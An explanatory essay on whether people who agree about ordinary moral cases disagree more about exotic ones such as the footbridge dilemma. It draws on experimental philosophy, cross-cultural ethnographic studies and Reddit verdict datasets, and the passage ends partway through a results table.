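# Do people who agree on ordinary moral cases disagree more on exotic ones?

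## The question and how agreement is measured

Moral agreement is the extent to which people reach the same verdict on the same act. Nearly everyone thinks it wrong to push a child off a swing in order to use it, but people disagree about the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Most people have seen something like the quarrel over the swing, and hardly anyone has faced a choice like the one on the bridge, so people may agree more about familiar situations than strange ones. The two questions are whether agreement falls as cases get stranger and whether strangeness is what makes it fall. The answers matter for any attempt to predict human judgment in situations that nobody has judged yet, including attempts to build AI systems that follow that judgment.

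Much of the evidence comes from experimental philosophy and neighbouring parts of psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* describes the field's moral branch as the empirical study of moral intuitions, judgments and behaviour. A researcher typically describes a case to a sample of people, asks for their verdict, and varies some detail between groups.

### What counts as an exotic case

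Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, gave the usual definition of an unfamiliar problem in a 2014 article on whether brain science matters for ethics. He needed it for an argument about when to trust moral intuition, but it can be used for other purposes. An unfamiliar problem is one with which people have "inadequate evolutionary, cultural, or personal experience" (quoted in Lott 2016, *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*). Humans may fear snakes because of what happened to their ancestors. They fear guns because their culture has taught them to, and hot stoves after touching one. People who have never been harmed by a gun still fear guns, so one kind of experience can be enough to make a thing familiar.

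Here, an exotic (or unfamiliar) case is a moral situation with which people have little or no evolutionary, cultural or personal experience. An ordinary case is one of a kind that most respondents have met, heard about or learned to judge.

An exotic scene can still consist of familiar parts. Few people have stood on a bridge above a runaway trolley, but most have known trust and betrayal, have used someone or felt used, and have had to choose when no option was entirely good. For this reason, the lecture notes *Which Moral Scenarios Are Unfamiliar?* raise the possibility that the footbridge dilemma is entirely familiar. They leave this open, because proving it would require listing every part that matters to the judgment, showing that people know each of them, and showing that combining them adds nothing new. The last step looks hardest. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, compares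 a trolley dilemma to a new model of car, whose builders know all the materials and engineering but have never built that car before. In the footbridge dilemma, the combination is new because violence against an innocent man, which ordinarily only does harm, also saves five lives.

A case can also seem less familiar than it is. The notes *Cognitive Miracles*, from the same lecture course, give the example of cartoons. Humans did not evolve among flat moving drawings, yet people seem to follow cartoons easily because the mind's rules for tracking physical objects also work for drawn ones. Strictly speaking, then, we can't tell whether a moral case is unfamiliar without knowing which rules moral intuition follows, and arguably nobody knows them. Researchers can use experience as a cruder test by asking respondents whether they have met or heard of anything like the case.

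Dale thinks we should drop the notion of familiarity altogether, partly because it has no natural cut-off. A learner driver has never driven, but can already judge distances, read signs and track moving objects, and has sat in cars since childhood. At the other extreme, no decision ever repeats an earlier one exactly. Familiarity also varies from person to person. Climate change, for example, is an old subject to the daughter of two climate scientists and a new one to her friend. Both points are correct, but they are a bigger problem for Greene than for a study of agreement. Greene argues that people should distrust their intuitions about unfamiliar problems, so he needs a line between those problems and the rest. To test whether agreement falls as cases get stranger, we only need to put the cases in order, and few people would dispute that the swing is more familiar than the footbridge.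 But because familiarity varies between people, a case is ordinary or exotic only for a particular population. A quarrel over a dowry may be ordinary in one country and exotic in another.

Greene suggests two signs that a problem is probably unfamiliar. One is that it arose from recent cultural developments, and the other is that people disagree about it. *Cognitive Miracles* quotes Greene as writing that "we can use disagreement as a proxy for lack of familiarity". Greene reasons that if two parties know the facts and still disagree about what to do, their intuitions probably conflict, so at least one party's intuitions are wrong. Using this proxy here would make the question circular, because exotic cases would show more disagreement no matter how people actually judge. Dale also objects that people often disagree about familiar problems. Abortion is on Greene's list of modern problems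 that divide people, but most adults have heard it argued over for years, so it is an ordinary case by the definition above. Cases therefore have to be sorted into ordinary and exotic by what respondents have experienced, before anyone looks at their answers.

### Three kinds of disagreement and how to measure them

The Stanford Encyclopedia retells a story from Herodotus in which the Persian emperor Darius asked the Greeks at his court what price would persuade them to eat the bodies of their dead fathers. They answered that no price would. Darius then asked members of an Indian people what would make them burn their dead fathers, and they cried out in horror. The two groups disagree as much as possible, although there is no disagreement within either group.

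Within-group disagreement is how evenly the members of one population split over a case. Between-group spread is how far apart different populations' average verdicts are on the same case. Either can be large while the other is zero. If every country split evenly over the footbridge case, within-group disagreement would be at its maximum and between-group spread would be zero. Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, attributes much public controversy to the pattern in Herodotus, in which each group's moral intuitions are common sense to its members but incompatible with those of other groups.

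People can also have a shared ranking, which means they agree on which of several cases is worse even where they disagree on the verdict in each. One person may think it permissible both to push the man off the bridge and to divert the trolley with a switch so that it kills one person on another track, but find the push much harder to accept. Another may condemn both acts and condemn the push more. They disagree about whether each act is permissible but rank the two acts the same way. Greene reports that people from a wide range of cultures typically judge the push to be worse than the switch.

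The simplest measure of within-group disagreement is the majority's share. If 80% of respondents call an act wrong, the majority's share is 80%. With two possible answers, it ranges from 50% (an even split) to 100% (everyone agrees).

A second measure is the chance that two respondents picked at random disagree. Suppose a share p of a large population says yes, so that 1 − p says no. The chance that the first person picked says yes and the second says no is p(1 − p). The chance of the reverse is the same, so the total is 2p(1 − p). Three invented shares show how it behaves:

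| Share saying yes | Calculation | Chance that two people disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 | about 10% |
| 80% | 2 × 0.80 × 0.20 | 32% |
| 50% | 2 × 0.50 × 0.50 | 50% |

This is a standard way to measure how mixed a population is. The Census Bureau's *The Chance That Two People Chosen at Random Are of Different Race* (2021) applies the same idea to U.S. racial and ethnic groups, under the name Diversity Index.

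The two measures always put yes-or-no cases in the same order, but they give different impressions of how far apart the cases are. When the majority falls from 95% to 80%, the chance that a random pair of respondents disagrees more than triples, from about 10% to 32%. When the majority falls from 65% to 50%, that chance rises only from about 46% to 50%. Two ordinary cases with 95% and 80% agreement may therefore both sound like consensus, even though pairs disagree much more often in the second. The number of possible answers also matters. With three equally popular answers, the chance of disagreement rises to two in three, so a comparison between cases is fair only if respondents had the same options in each.

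The simplest measure of spread between groups is the range of their averages, which is the highest average minus the lowest. If 40% of respondents in one country approve of an act, 55% in another and 70% in a third, the range is 30 percentage points. Adding a country can widen the range but never narrow it, and small samples inflate it by chance, so a range across forty countries is not directly comparable to a range across three.

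When an international survey pools everyone into a single sample, its overall figures don't show whether people disagree within countries or between them. Suppose two countries are the same size, and 95% of people approve of an act in one and 5% in the other. Two random people from the same country disagree about 10% of the time, and two from different countries about 90% of the time. In the combined sample, the approval rate is 50% and two random people disagree 50% of the time. Both figures would be the same if each country were evenly split.

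Rating scales cause a similar problem. Many studies have people rate how wrong an act is on a scale of, say, one to seven, and report the average. An average of four could mean that most people chose a rating near the middle or that two groups chose opposite ends, and only the spread of the individual ratings can distinguish these cases. Measuring shared ranking doesn't require the same care with units, because it only involves counting the people, or the populations, that rank one act as worse than the other.

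### Familiarity and conflict

The swing and the footbridge differ in more than familiarity. Wanting a turn on the swing is no excuse for hurting a child, and so nothing that most people care about speaks for the push. On the footbridge there is a great deal to be said on each side, since the push saves five people and also kills a man who had no part in the danger. Conflict, in this sense, is the degree to which considerations that people care about, such as saving lives and not killing, favour different verdicts in a case. Familiarity and conflict can vary separately, which gives four kinds of case:

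| | Low conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | Pushing a child off a swing | A bitter family dispute |
| **Exotic** | Torturing an intelligent alien for fun | The footbridge dilemma |

The family dispute might be between two sisters whose mother has dementia and wants to stay in her own house. One sister thinks they must respect her wishes, the other thinks she will fall and die there, and neither has the money or time to look after her properly. Such arguments are ordinary, and relatives who agree on nearly everything else can stop speaking to each other over them.

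The alien is the less obvious example, but limited evidence suggests that people have settled views about how aliens may be treated, though no one has met one. In Nautilus' *Do Aliens Have Inalienable Rights?* (2017), the philosopher Peter Singer describes asking students whether scientists could permissibly have killed and dissected E.T., the stranded visitor of Steven Spielberg's film, for extremely interesting research. The students unanimously said no. This is a classroom anecdote about a character whom the film makes lovable, and students of a well-known defender of animals may not be typical. Still, they rejected the killing even though it would have served science, and torture for fun has no comparable justification.

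Some experiments suggest why the alien's strangeness might matter so little. In *The Two Sources of Moral Standing*, Sytsma and Machery (2012) found that ordinary people judge which beings matter morally by two separate cues: whether a being can feel pain and pleasure, and how complex its thinking and way of life are. An intelligent alien that suffers has both, so the cues favour the same answer. If that account is right, making the alien brilliant but unable to feel anything might raise the conflict without making the case much stranger, because the cues would then favour different answers.

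The alien case and the footbridge case are both exotic by the test of experience. The alien case may be only superficially exotic, like the cartoon, because everyone already knows that torture is wrong. But the footbridge case also has familiar parts, so the same reasoning would apply to it, and it would then be hard to say what counts as exotic at all. If people call a strange case "really familiar" whenever respondents agree about it, they bring back the circularity in Greene's proxy.

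Most informal arguments about strangeness compare the swing with the footbridge, but those cases differ in both conflict and strangeness, so the comparison can't show which one drives disagreement. Suppose two random people disagree 10% of the time about the swing and 45% of the time about the footbridge. This would happen if only conflict mattered, with 10% disagreement on every low-conflict case and 45% on every high-conflict one. It would also happen if only strangeness mattered, with 10% on every ordinary case and 45% on every exotic one. The family dispute, which is ordinary but high-conflict, and the alien, which is exotic but low-conflict, can distinguish these explanations. People would disagree more about the family dispute if only conflict mattered, and more about the alien if only strangeness did. Strangeness might also increase disagreement only when there is already something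 to be said on both sides, and detecting that would take cases with all four combinations of conflict and strangeness.

The cleanest test would keep the moral conflict the same and change only how familiar the setting is. In a true experiment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, researchers randomly assign people to different conditions and compare the results. Half the respondents might read about a choice between two patients in a hospital, and the other half about the same choice, with the same numbers of lives at stake, on a colony ship between stars. The new setting could still bring in new considerations, such as doubt about whether the stated facts could be true, so researchers would need an independent check that the conflict had stayed the same. They could ask respondents how torn they felt or what reasons they saw on each side, but they could not use the size of the split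 between respondents, because that is what they are trying to explain.

The choice of cases adds a further bias. Philosophers are drawn to fine distinctions and edge cases, and they often invent scenarios to set one principle against another. Thought experiments that everyone agrees about also rarely earn recognition. The strange cases in the literature therefore mostly involve high conflict, and the alien's cell of the grid, for strange cases with low conflict, is close to empty.

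## Why people who agree on ordinary cases might split on strange ones

If people who agree on ordinary cases do disagree more on strange ones, one possible reason is that they never followed the same rule. Scott Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, argues that everyone learns morality from roughly the same everyday examples and that several different rules fit those examples about equally well. People who have learned different rules may not notice the difference until they meet an unusual case.

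### Different rules from the same examples

Alexander's main illustration is happiness. Scandinavian countries rank highest in surveys where people rate their lives from 0 to 10, while Latin American countries rank highest in surveys about positive emotion. No one doubts that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain, since the millionaire is ahead on every measure. A child who learns the word "happy" from pairs like that never finds out whether it means being satisfied with life or feeling good. If she then hears about a satisfied but seldom cheerful Finn and a cheerful but less satisfied Costa Rican, she will still have an opinion about which is happier, and another child may have the opposite opinion, even if the two would have agreed on 99.9% of the questions they had met before.

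Moral words could work the same way. Utilitarians judge acts by how much well-being they produce, and deontologists judge them by rules and duties. Both agree with religious believers that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good. They disagree when each theory is taken to its extreme. In Alexander's caricature, the utilitarian ends up filling the universe with rats on heroin, and the believer ends up singing hymns in giant cubes of semiprecious stone. The theories are like Bay Area train lines that share a track from Balboa Park to West Oakland and then run to opposite sides of the map. People judging ordinary cases are still on the shared track, where it doesn't matter which line they take.

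The title refers to the statistical fact that even when two traits correlate strongly, the person who has the most of one rarely has the most of the other. The person with the strongest arm, for example, usually doesn't have the strongest grip. Alexander doubts that this comparison fits morality, and he seems right. People with very strong arms still have fairly strong grips, but a religious believer would find the utilitarian's ideal universe abhorrent. Mild differences can become opposite verdicts only if the correlation breaks down.

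### A worked example with two judges

Suppose two judges, Maya and Tom, score how wrong an act is based on how much harm it does and how badly it breaks a rule. Maya gives harm a weight of 0.7 and rule-breaking a weight of 0.3, and Tom does the reverse. Let r be the correlation between harm and rule-breaking across all the acts they judge. It is close to 1 if more harmful acts nearly always break rules more badly, and negative if more harmful acts tend to break rules less badly.

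If each feature has a variance of 1, the covariance of the judges' scores (how far they rise and fall together) is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 + (0.7² + 0.3²)r, which comes to 0.42 + 0.58r. Each judge's scores have a variance of 0.58 + 0.42r. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between the judges:

(0.42 + 0.58r) / (0.58 + 0.42r)

The last column of this table assumes that the two features follow a joint bell curve:

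| Correlation between harm and rule-breaking | Correlation between the judges' scores | Chance that the judges rank two random acts in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 6% |
| 0 | 0.72 | 24% |
| −0.9 | −0.50 | 67% |

In the first row, Maya and Tom seem to have the same values. Their parents could have corrected them for years without discovering that their weights differed. In the last row, their weights are unchanged, but they disagree on two-thirds of the pairs of acts.

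For a single act, Maya's total score minus Tom's is 0.4 times the gap between harm and rule-breaking. The next table gives four acts invented scores from 0 to 10, with harm counted net of any lives saved. A judge calls an act wrong if its total score is above 5.

| Act | Harm | Rule-breaking | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugging a pensioner | 9 | 9 | 9.0 (wrong) | 9.0 (wrong) |
| Telling a widow with dementia that her husband is at work | 1 | 8 | 3.1 (not wrong) | 5.9 (wrong) |
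| Torturing an intelligent alien for fun | 9 | 9 | 9.0 (wrong) | 9.0 (wrong) |
| Pushing the man off the footbridge | 2 | 9 | 4.1 (not wrong) | 6.9 (wrong) |

The judges agree about the alien and disagree about the lie, although the lie is far more familiar. The calculation doesn't include strangeness, which can matter only indirectly, if strange cases separate harm from rule-breaking more often than ordinary cases do. There is some reason to expect that, because people made many of their rules for circumstances in which breaking them did harm. A reader who commented on Alexander's post suggested that technology has been making rival moralities diverge since about 1800, and gave factory farming as an example. But everyday cases also separate harm from rule-breaking, as when people tell harmless lies or do harm legally.

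High stakes can increase disagreement, because multiplying both features by a hundred also multiplies the gap between them by a hundred. A gap of zero stays at zero.

One person can also hold both judges' standards. Alexander describes trying to follow every moral standard at once and finding all of their conclusions awful once they diverge. If most people are like this, strange cases would divide people from each other and also leave individuals torn.

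The example leaves out a lot, including people who treat a rule as absolute. They won't break it, however much harm that would prevent, so weights don't describe them well. And if everyone had Maya's weights, people would still agree when the features were separated. We need evidence to know how much real people's weights differ.

### When ordinary judgment stops working

Strange cases might also interfere with judgment itself. That is the view of Edouard Machery (2017), in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, a critique of the "method of cases", in which philosophers describe a situation, judge what is true of it and use the judgment for or against a theory. Machery is not a sceptic about judgment in general. People are good at telling right from wrong in usual circumstances, and they judge most situations in newspapers and novels reliably. The trouble comes from three "disturbing" characteristics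 that philosophical cases tend to have:

- **Unusualness:** ordinary life gives people no chance to practise on situations of this sort.
- **Atypicality:** the case separates properties that normally occur together, so rules of thumb stop working.
- **Entanglement:** details that only make the story vivid affect the verdict, as they might if the man on the footbridge had the same name as a reader's brother.

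Atypicality divides Maya and Tom. Unusualness, by contrast, could make people waver or guess even when everything they care about favours the same verdict. Of the three, unusualness is the closest to strangeness itself.

Machery uses surveys of how people respond to philosophical cases to support two arguments. In one, the argument from unreliability, Machery claims that answers to most of the cases researchers have tested vary with who is answering, or with the wording and order of the questions. These influences make the answers unreliable, so philosophers should suspend judgment about a case unless they know it is an exception. Machery concedes that single effects are rarely very large, but thinks they can add up.

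The other argument is that epistemic peers, people who are equally well placed to judge a case, should suspend judgment when they disagree about it. Most of the tested cases divide people, and the people on each side are peers. Philosophers don't count as experts, because they have no special skill at judging such cases. Someone might reply that the two sides only use a word differently, like the children who learned different meanings of "happy". Machery answers that philosophers would then have no good reason to study what they happen to mean by the word instead of what others mean by it.

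Strohminger, in a review of *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, objects that Machery's arguments may rely on the method of cases, which he proposes to ban. To conclude that a certain survey result shows unreliability, Machery has to judge a described situation, which looks like a use of that method. This is a problem for the ban, but it does little to weaken the psychological claim that unusual cases disturb judgment. The argument from disagreement doesn't bear on that claim either, since it assumes disagreement and doesn't explain it.

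### Strange stories that people agree about

Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, defends the method of cases on the grounds that it uses ordinary abilities. According to *Are Gettier cases disturbing?* (Hawke and Schoonen, 2020), his defence is that people judge imagined cases in the same way as everyday what-ifs, so distrusting such judgments in general would mean distrusting much of ordinary thought. A case's rarity alone is no reason to distrust judgments about it, because almost any situation is improbable under some description. But Williamson accepts that people may be less reliable about far-fetched possibilities than everyday ones.

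Hawke and Schoonen add that a philosophical case need not have any of Machery's disturbing characteristics. Their example is a Gettier case, a story in which someone has a true and well-supported belief but is right only by luck. Paul Jones's wife Mary hasn't come home, so he phones a hospital and learns that a Mary Jones has arrived there after a car crash. That patient is another woman with the same name, but his wife is in a different hospital after a heart attack. Readers have to judge whether Paul knows that his wife is in hospital or only believes it.

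In a study that Hawke and Schoonen cite of more than 2,000 people across 23 countries and 16 languages, between 70% and 90% of respondents said no, apart from one small group. The question is about knowledge, not morality, but the result shows that people in very different places can largely agree about an odd, contrived story.

Hawke and Schoonen explain the agreement by splitting the story into two ordinary parts. In the first, Paul's call gives him no information about his wife. In the second, she happens to be in hospital, so his belief is true. The first part is enough to show that he doesn't know where she is, wherever that may be. A strange combination of ordinary parts can therefore be easy to judge.

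The same method doesn't work on the footbridge case. The killing and the rescue are each easy to judge alone, but neither clearly settles the matter regardless of the other. People who refuse to push think the killing settles it, and people who would push disagree. So Paul's story may be easy because it contains so little conflict.

Even similar stories can produce different amounts of agreement. In another study that Hawke and Schoonen discuss, 85% of respondents denied that Paul knew, but only 63% denied that someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock knows the time. Two random respondents would disagree about 26% of the time on Paul's story and 47% of the time on the clock. Hawke and Schoonen argue that the stories differ in more than their details, since Paul's usually reliable source misleads him once, while the useless clock happens to be right once.

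The two sides also disagree about how many cases to distrust. Machery compares philosophical cases to a brand of eggs, some of which carry Salmonella. He argues that it makes sense to avoid the whole brand even without knowing which eggs are bad. Hawke and Schoonen reply with a 2017 Dutch scare over eggs containing the insecticide fipronil, in which officials used serial numbers printed on the eggs to list the suspect ones. They think philosophers can often identify the suspect cases too. But the cases they treat as suspect include two sacrificial dilemmas, in which killing one person, or letting that person die, saves several others. Their reply therefore defends Paul's story against Machery's doubts, but not the trolley cases.

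### Gut reactions without the right training

Greene's *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014) gives another reason for doubt, arguing that people should distrust their intuitions about unfamiliar problems. According to Dale's account of the argument, people judge partly by fast emotional reactions, which need training, and partly by slower conscious reasoning, which handles new problems better.

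In a later paper, Greene explains how good training can give bad results. Experimenters can train a rat to press a lever for food, then feed it until it no longer wants any. Under some conditions, the rat still presses the lever when put back, because it has learned to value pressing the lever for its own sake. Greene thinks that people have similarly learned to recoil from violence, since violence nearly always does harm. On his account, they recoil even in the footbridge case, where violence produces the best outcome available, because they learned the response in situations unlike it.

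This can't explain disagreement by itself, because poor training can produce a shared error as easily as a split. Rats with the same training would all go on pressing the lever, and people with the same gut reaction could all condemn the push, even if they were mistaken.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Greene says that a person's verdict depends on how much they rely on their gut reaction when it competes with the thought that saving more lives is better. Some people rely on it more than others, and studies have linked this to how reflectively they think in general. The difference doesn't show in ordinary cases, because gut feeling and a count of costs and benefits both lead people to condemn acts such as pushing someone off a footbridge because of how they dress. In the footbridge dilemma, the two conflict. The resulting disagreement has the same structure as Maya and Tom's, with reasoning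 and gut feeling in place of harm and rule-breaking.

How much weight people give to rules and to consequences may also depend on luck. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (2025) reports four experiments on whether people learn from the results of past choices when to follow a rule and when to weigh consequences. If they do, someone who broke a promise for a good reason and regretted it might come to trust rules more than someone who did the same and found it turned out well.

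### Railton's reply

Peter Railton, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, thinks this picture underestimates intuition. In *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014), he draws on research suggesting that the emotional system learns flexibly and keeps updating its evaluations, instead of giving fixed responses. In *Moral Learning* (2017), he describes rats that have explored a maze. While they rest, their brain activity traces routes through it, including shortcuts they have never taken. If human intuition also builds models of the world, experience could prepare people for situations they have never met.

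Railton has applied this to trolley dilemmas. Blumenthal-Barby, in *In Defense of Intuition*, reports the rough results from a lecture in 2016:

| Act | Share who would do it | Trust in a friend who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a switch so that the trolley kills one person instead of five | 70% | About the same |
| Push a man off the footbridge | 30% | Lower |
| Push a fellow bus passenger into terrorists to set off their bombs | 70% | Higher |
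| Beckon a man onto the track so that the trolley hits him instead of five others | 30% | Lower |

Most people approve of one push and reject the other, so they are not just reacting to pushing. Railton proposes that they imagine what sort of person would do each act and ask whether they could trust that person. On this view, their answers follow a consistent pattern and look erratic only because the pattern is hard to see in the stories.

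Trust might explain why the majority changes sides from one act to another, but it doesn't explain why about 30% of people are in the minority in each case. The split is about 70–30 in every row, which means two random people would disagree about 42% of the time. The polls were also informal, and all four cases are both exotic and high in conflict, so the polls can't show the effect of strangeness alone.

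Greene describes his dispute with Railton as one of emphasis, and quotes Railton's own warning that intuitions will be biased if the experience behind them was unrepresentative. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, a reply to Railton in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, argues that even a sophisticated learning process doesn't entitle philosophers to rely on their intuitions without giving reasons to trust them. The dispute is about whether intuitions are correct. People could share a bad intuition or disagree over a reasonable one, so we need separate evidence about whether they agree.

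### How philosophers choose their cases

Philosophers have good reason to favor cases in which principles conflict. Rival theories often lead to the same judgments about everyday situations, as Hawke and Schoonen point out, so testing one against another requires a case on which they differ.

Suppose that Maya and Tom live in a world where harm and rule-breaking correlate at 0.9, and that each calls an act wrong if it scores above average. They give opposite verdicts on about 6% of acts. If a philosopher writes up only those acts, Maya and Tom will disagree on every published case, even though they judge as they did before and none of the cases needs to be strange.

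The chosen cases will often be strange too, because ordinary life seldom separates two considerations cleanly. Greene values trolley dilemmas for this reason, as "artificial high-contrast stimuli" that help researchers tell mental processes apart. Published cases could therefore show a strong link between strangeness and disagreement even if strangeness did not cause disagreement.

Writers also select the ordinary cases. When they want an example of a clear wrong, they choose one that nobody will dispute, such as the child on the swing. Anyone who compares the swing with the footbridge is therefore comparing a case picked for agreement with one picked for conflict.

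Machery accepts that the kind of case philosophers use in argument "tends, non-accidentally, to elicit cognitive artifacts or a diversity of responses". That helps an argument about philosophers' methods, because those are the cases they use. But it makes these cases a poor sample for learning how people would judge strange situations in general.

### What each view predicts

If Alexander is right, people should disagree more when a case involves conflict, whether or not the case is strange. Researchers should also be able to predict people's answers about exotic cases from their answers about ordinary dilemmas. For example, someone who condemns the kind lie to the widow should be more likely to condemn the push.

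If Machery is right about unusualness, people should have trouble with strange cases even when conflict is low. Their answers should also change more when researchers reword or reorder the cases. Maya and Tom, by contrast, disagree because each applies a stable rule, so asking them again wouldn't change their verdicts.

On Greene's view, people's verdicts should depend on how much they reason, and they should disagree most where gut feeling and reasoning conflict. They could still be nearly unanimous about a very strange case if almost everyone follows the gut reaction. If Railton is right, people should rank unfamiliar acts in much the same order rather than answer at random, and that order should depend on something they already know how to judge, such as whether they could trust the person who acted.

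Strange cases with low conflict would best distinguish Alexander's explanation from Machery's. If nearly everyone condemns torturing the alien, and still does when researchers change irrelevant details of the story, then unusualness alone probably does little to divide people.

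## How far people agree on ordinary cases

Strange cases can break up moral agreement only if people agree about ordinary ones. If they already disagree widely about lying, stealing and family duties, a 70–30 split over a trolley problem may not be unusual.

### Seven rules in sixty societies

The broadest evidence of agreement comes from anthropology. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) argue that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They predicted that every society would approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting property.

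They tested this on 60 societies from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies (detailed accounts of a society, usually by an anthropologist who lived there). The societies come from six regions, and the archive holds at least 1,200 pages on each society. A search found 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. Two of the authors read them all and recorded whether each one showed people treating any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third reader, who didn't know the hypothesis, checked the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and the three resolved disagreements by discussion.

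They ended up with 962 moral verdicts, 961 of them favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. But seven other paragraphs about Chuuk described people approving of respect for property.

Each of the 962 verdicts is an ethnographer's description of a whole society, so 961 out of 962 does not mean 99.9% agreement between people. An ethnographer can truthfully write that the Bemba of southern Africa deeply respect their elders even if a third of the Bemba privately do not. The result is therefore evidence that verdicts vary little between societies, but it is almost no evidence about how much people within a society disagree. Curry and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how strongly people held each value.

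The coding rules also made favourable verdicts easy to find, because coders counted any mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" by an ethnographer as approval. The categories were broad too. Nearly every society had property rights of some kind, but societies varied in who could own what, and some allowed slavery. More generally, *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of belief in punishing gods across 15 cultures, warns that databases of coded ethnographies have non-random gaps, unrepresentative samples of cultures and outdated coding schemes.

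Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the work to 256 societies by using software to count words associated with each value, such as "clan" for family, "gallant" for bravery and "birthright" for property. The table compares the share of societies in which each method found the value:

| Value | Human readers, 60 societies | Software, 256 societies |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 90% | 78% |
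| Helping family | 78% | 80% |
| Helping one's group | 73% | 90% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 72% | 74% |
| Deferring to superiors | 58% | 84% |
| Being brave (the software also counted generosity) | 53% | 81% |
| Dividing disputed goods fairly | 15% | 47% |

Readers found more of the seven values in societies with more paragraphs in the archive, so many of the gaps probably reflect what ethnographers happened to write down. A low figure for a value therefore doesn't mean that the other societies rejected it.

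The software was a poor substitute for human readers. Of the 579 already-coded paragraphs it flagged as being about family values, readers had found family values in only 110. A word count is also better evidence that a subject came up than of what people thought about it. So the extension covers many more societies, but with much weaker evidence about each.

Its most useful results may be the exceptions Alfano and colleagues found when they read some of the flagged paragraphs themselves. Bedouin took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle. Greek villagers admired an animal thief who got away with it, and so did his victims. The !Kung San of southern Africa did not value fighting and had no ideal of aggressive bravery.

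Direct surveys of ordinary people are rarer. In their supplement, Curry and colleagues list one in which people in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia rated antisocial acts. Respondents in the six countries broadly agreed about how much to tolerate and punish each act, and about which acts were worse. This is good evidence of a shared ranking, at least for offences serious enough to punish.

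### Theft, poison and accidents

In a published comment on Curry and colleagues, the psychologist Paul Bloom suggests an even simpler case on which everyone would agree. He says that anyone who walks up to a stranger and punches him in the face, in any community in the world, will have a lot to answer for. That is probably true, but people may disagree if the story changes slightly, such as if the blow is an accident.

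Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested changes of this kind on 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and the rural community of Storozhnitsa. Participants heard short stories about someone who hit another person, took a bag, poisoned a village well or broke a food taboo. Versions of the stories differed in whether the person acted on purpose or by accident, as when someone mistook the bag for his own, or in whether the person had a motive for the act or a reason not to do it. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the person's reputation.

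Overall, the odds of a rating one point harsher on a five-point scale were about 5 times as high when the act was intentional. They were 20 times as high for theft, 7 times for poisoning, and only 1.5 times for the food taboo. The effect was strongest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, while Barrett and colleagues found no significant overall effect among the Himba of southern Africa or on Yasawa, in Fiji. People in those two societies, and among the Hadza of Tanzania, judged accidental theft and poisoning about as harshly as deliberate theft and poisoning. The societies differed most over theft, arguably the most ordinary of the four acts.

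Only about 32 people took part in each society, and each person heard only some versions of the stories, so the theft result for any one society is based on perhaps 16 people per condition. The general pattern is more reliable than the result for the Himba or the Hadza alone.

The same participants also judged people who had an excuse for hitting someone. Almost everywhere, they largely forgave a person who hit in self-defence or to reach a bucket needed to put out a fire. Insanity was a good excuse in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, as was an honest mistake, in which a man tried to break up a fight that turned out to be a game. On Yasawa, neither was any excuse at all. No society excused a man for sincerely believing, against the view of his community, that hitting weak people toughens them up.

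The ten societies ranked the excuses in nearly the same order, although they disagreed about how much some of them excused. In the statistical model, the type of excuse explained more than eight times as much of the variation in how harshly people judged as the society did. Individuals also differed more from each other than societies did, so much of the disagreement about excuses was between people in the same society.

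### Quarrels from everyday life

The largest source of evidence on disagreement among neighbours is a Reddit forum called "Am I the Asshole?". People describe something they did, usually in a quarrel with family, friends or colleagues, and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users reply with a verdict.

Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020), in *Scruples*, collected 32,766 of these stories and 626,714 verdicts, mainly to test whether language models could predict the verdicts. Each commenter could blame the author, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. On some stories, all the commenters agreed. For example, all seven sided with an author who admitted shutting the door on an insurance salesperson after saying "Sorry, not interested".

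A typical story was more divisive. Lourie and colleagues estimated how well an ideal forecaster could predict individual verdicts if she knew the exact share of users who favoured each answer. Any remaining uncertainty would come from disagreement between users. On their measure, called cross-entropy, a unanimous story scores 0, an even split between two verdicts scores 0.69, and an even split between all five scores 1.61. They estimated an average of 0.74. A story would score about that if 80% of users chose one verdict, 10% chose another and the last 10% were spread over the other three. Two random users would then disagree 35% of the time. A mixture of unanimous and evenly split stories could also produce this average, but users would then disagree more often.

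Disagreement was about as common when people only had to say which of two acts was worse. Lourie and colleagues paired short descriptions of acts at random and showed each pair to at least five paid workers. All five thought it worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. On average, though, two random workers disagreed about a third of the time, as they would if opinion split 80–20. Many random pairs are presumably close calls, so this doesn't contradict the shared ranking of serious offences in the six-country survey.

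Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, analysed a much larger set from the same forum, with 369,161 stories and about 11 million verdicts. They sorted the stories into 29 types and calculated what share of verdicts, weighted by other users' votes, went against the author. These are some of the results:

| What the author may have done | Average share of verdicts against the author |
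|---|---|
| Cheated in a cooperative or trusting situation | 45% |
| Been deliberately dishonest | 43% |
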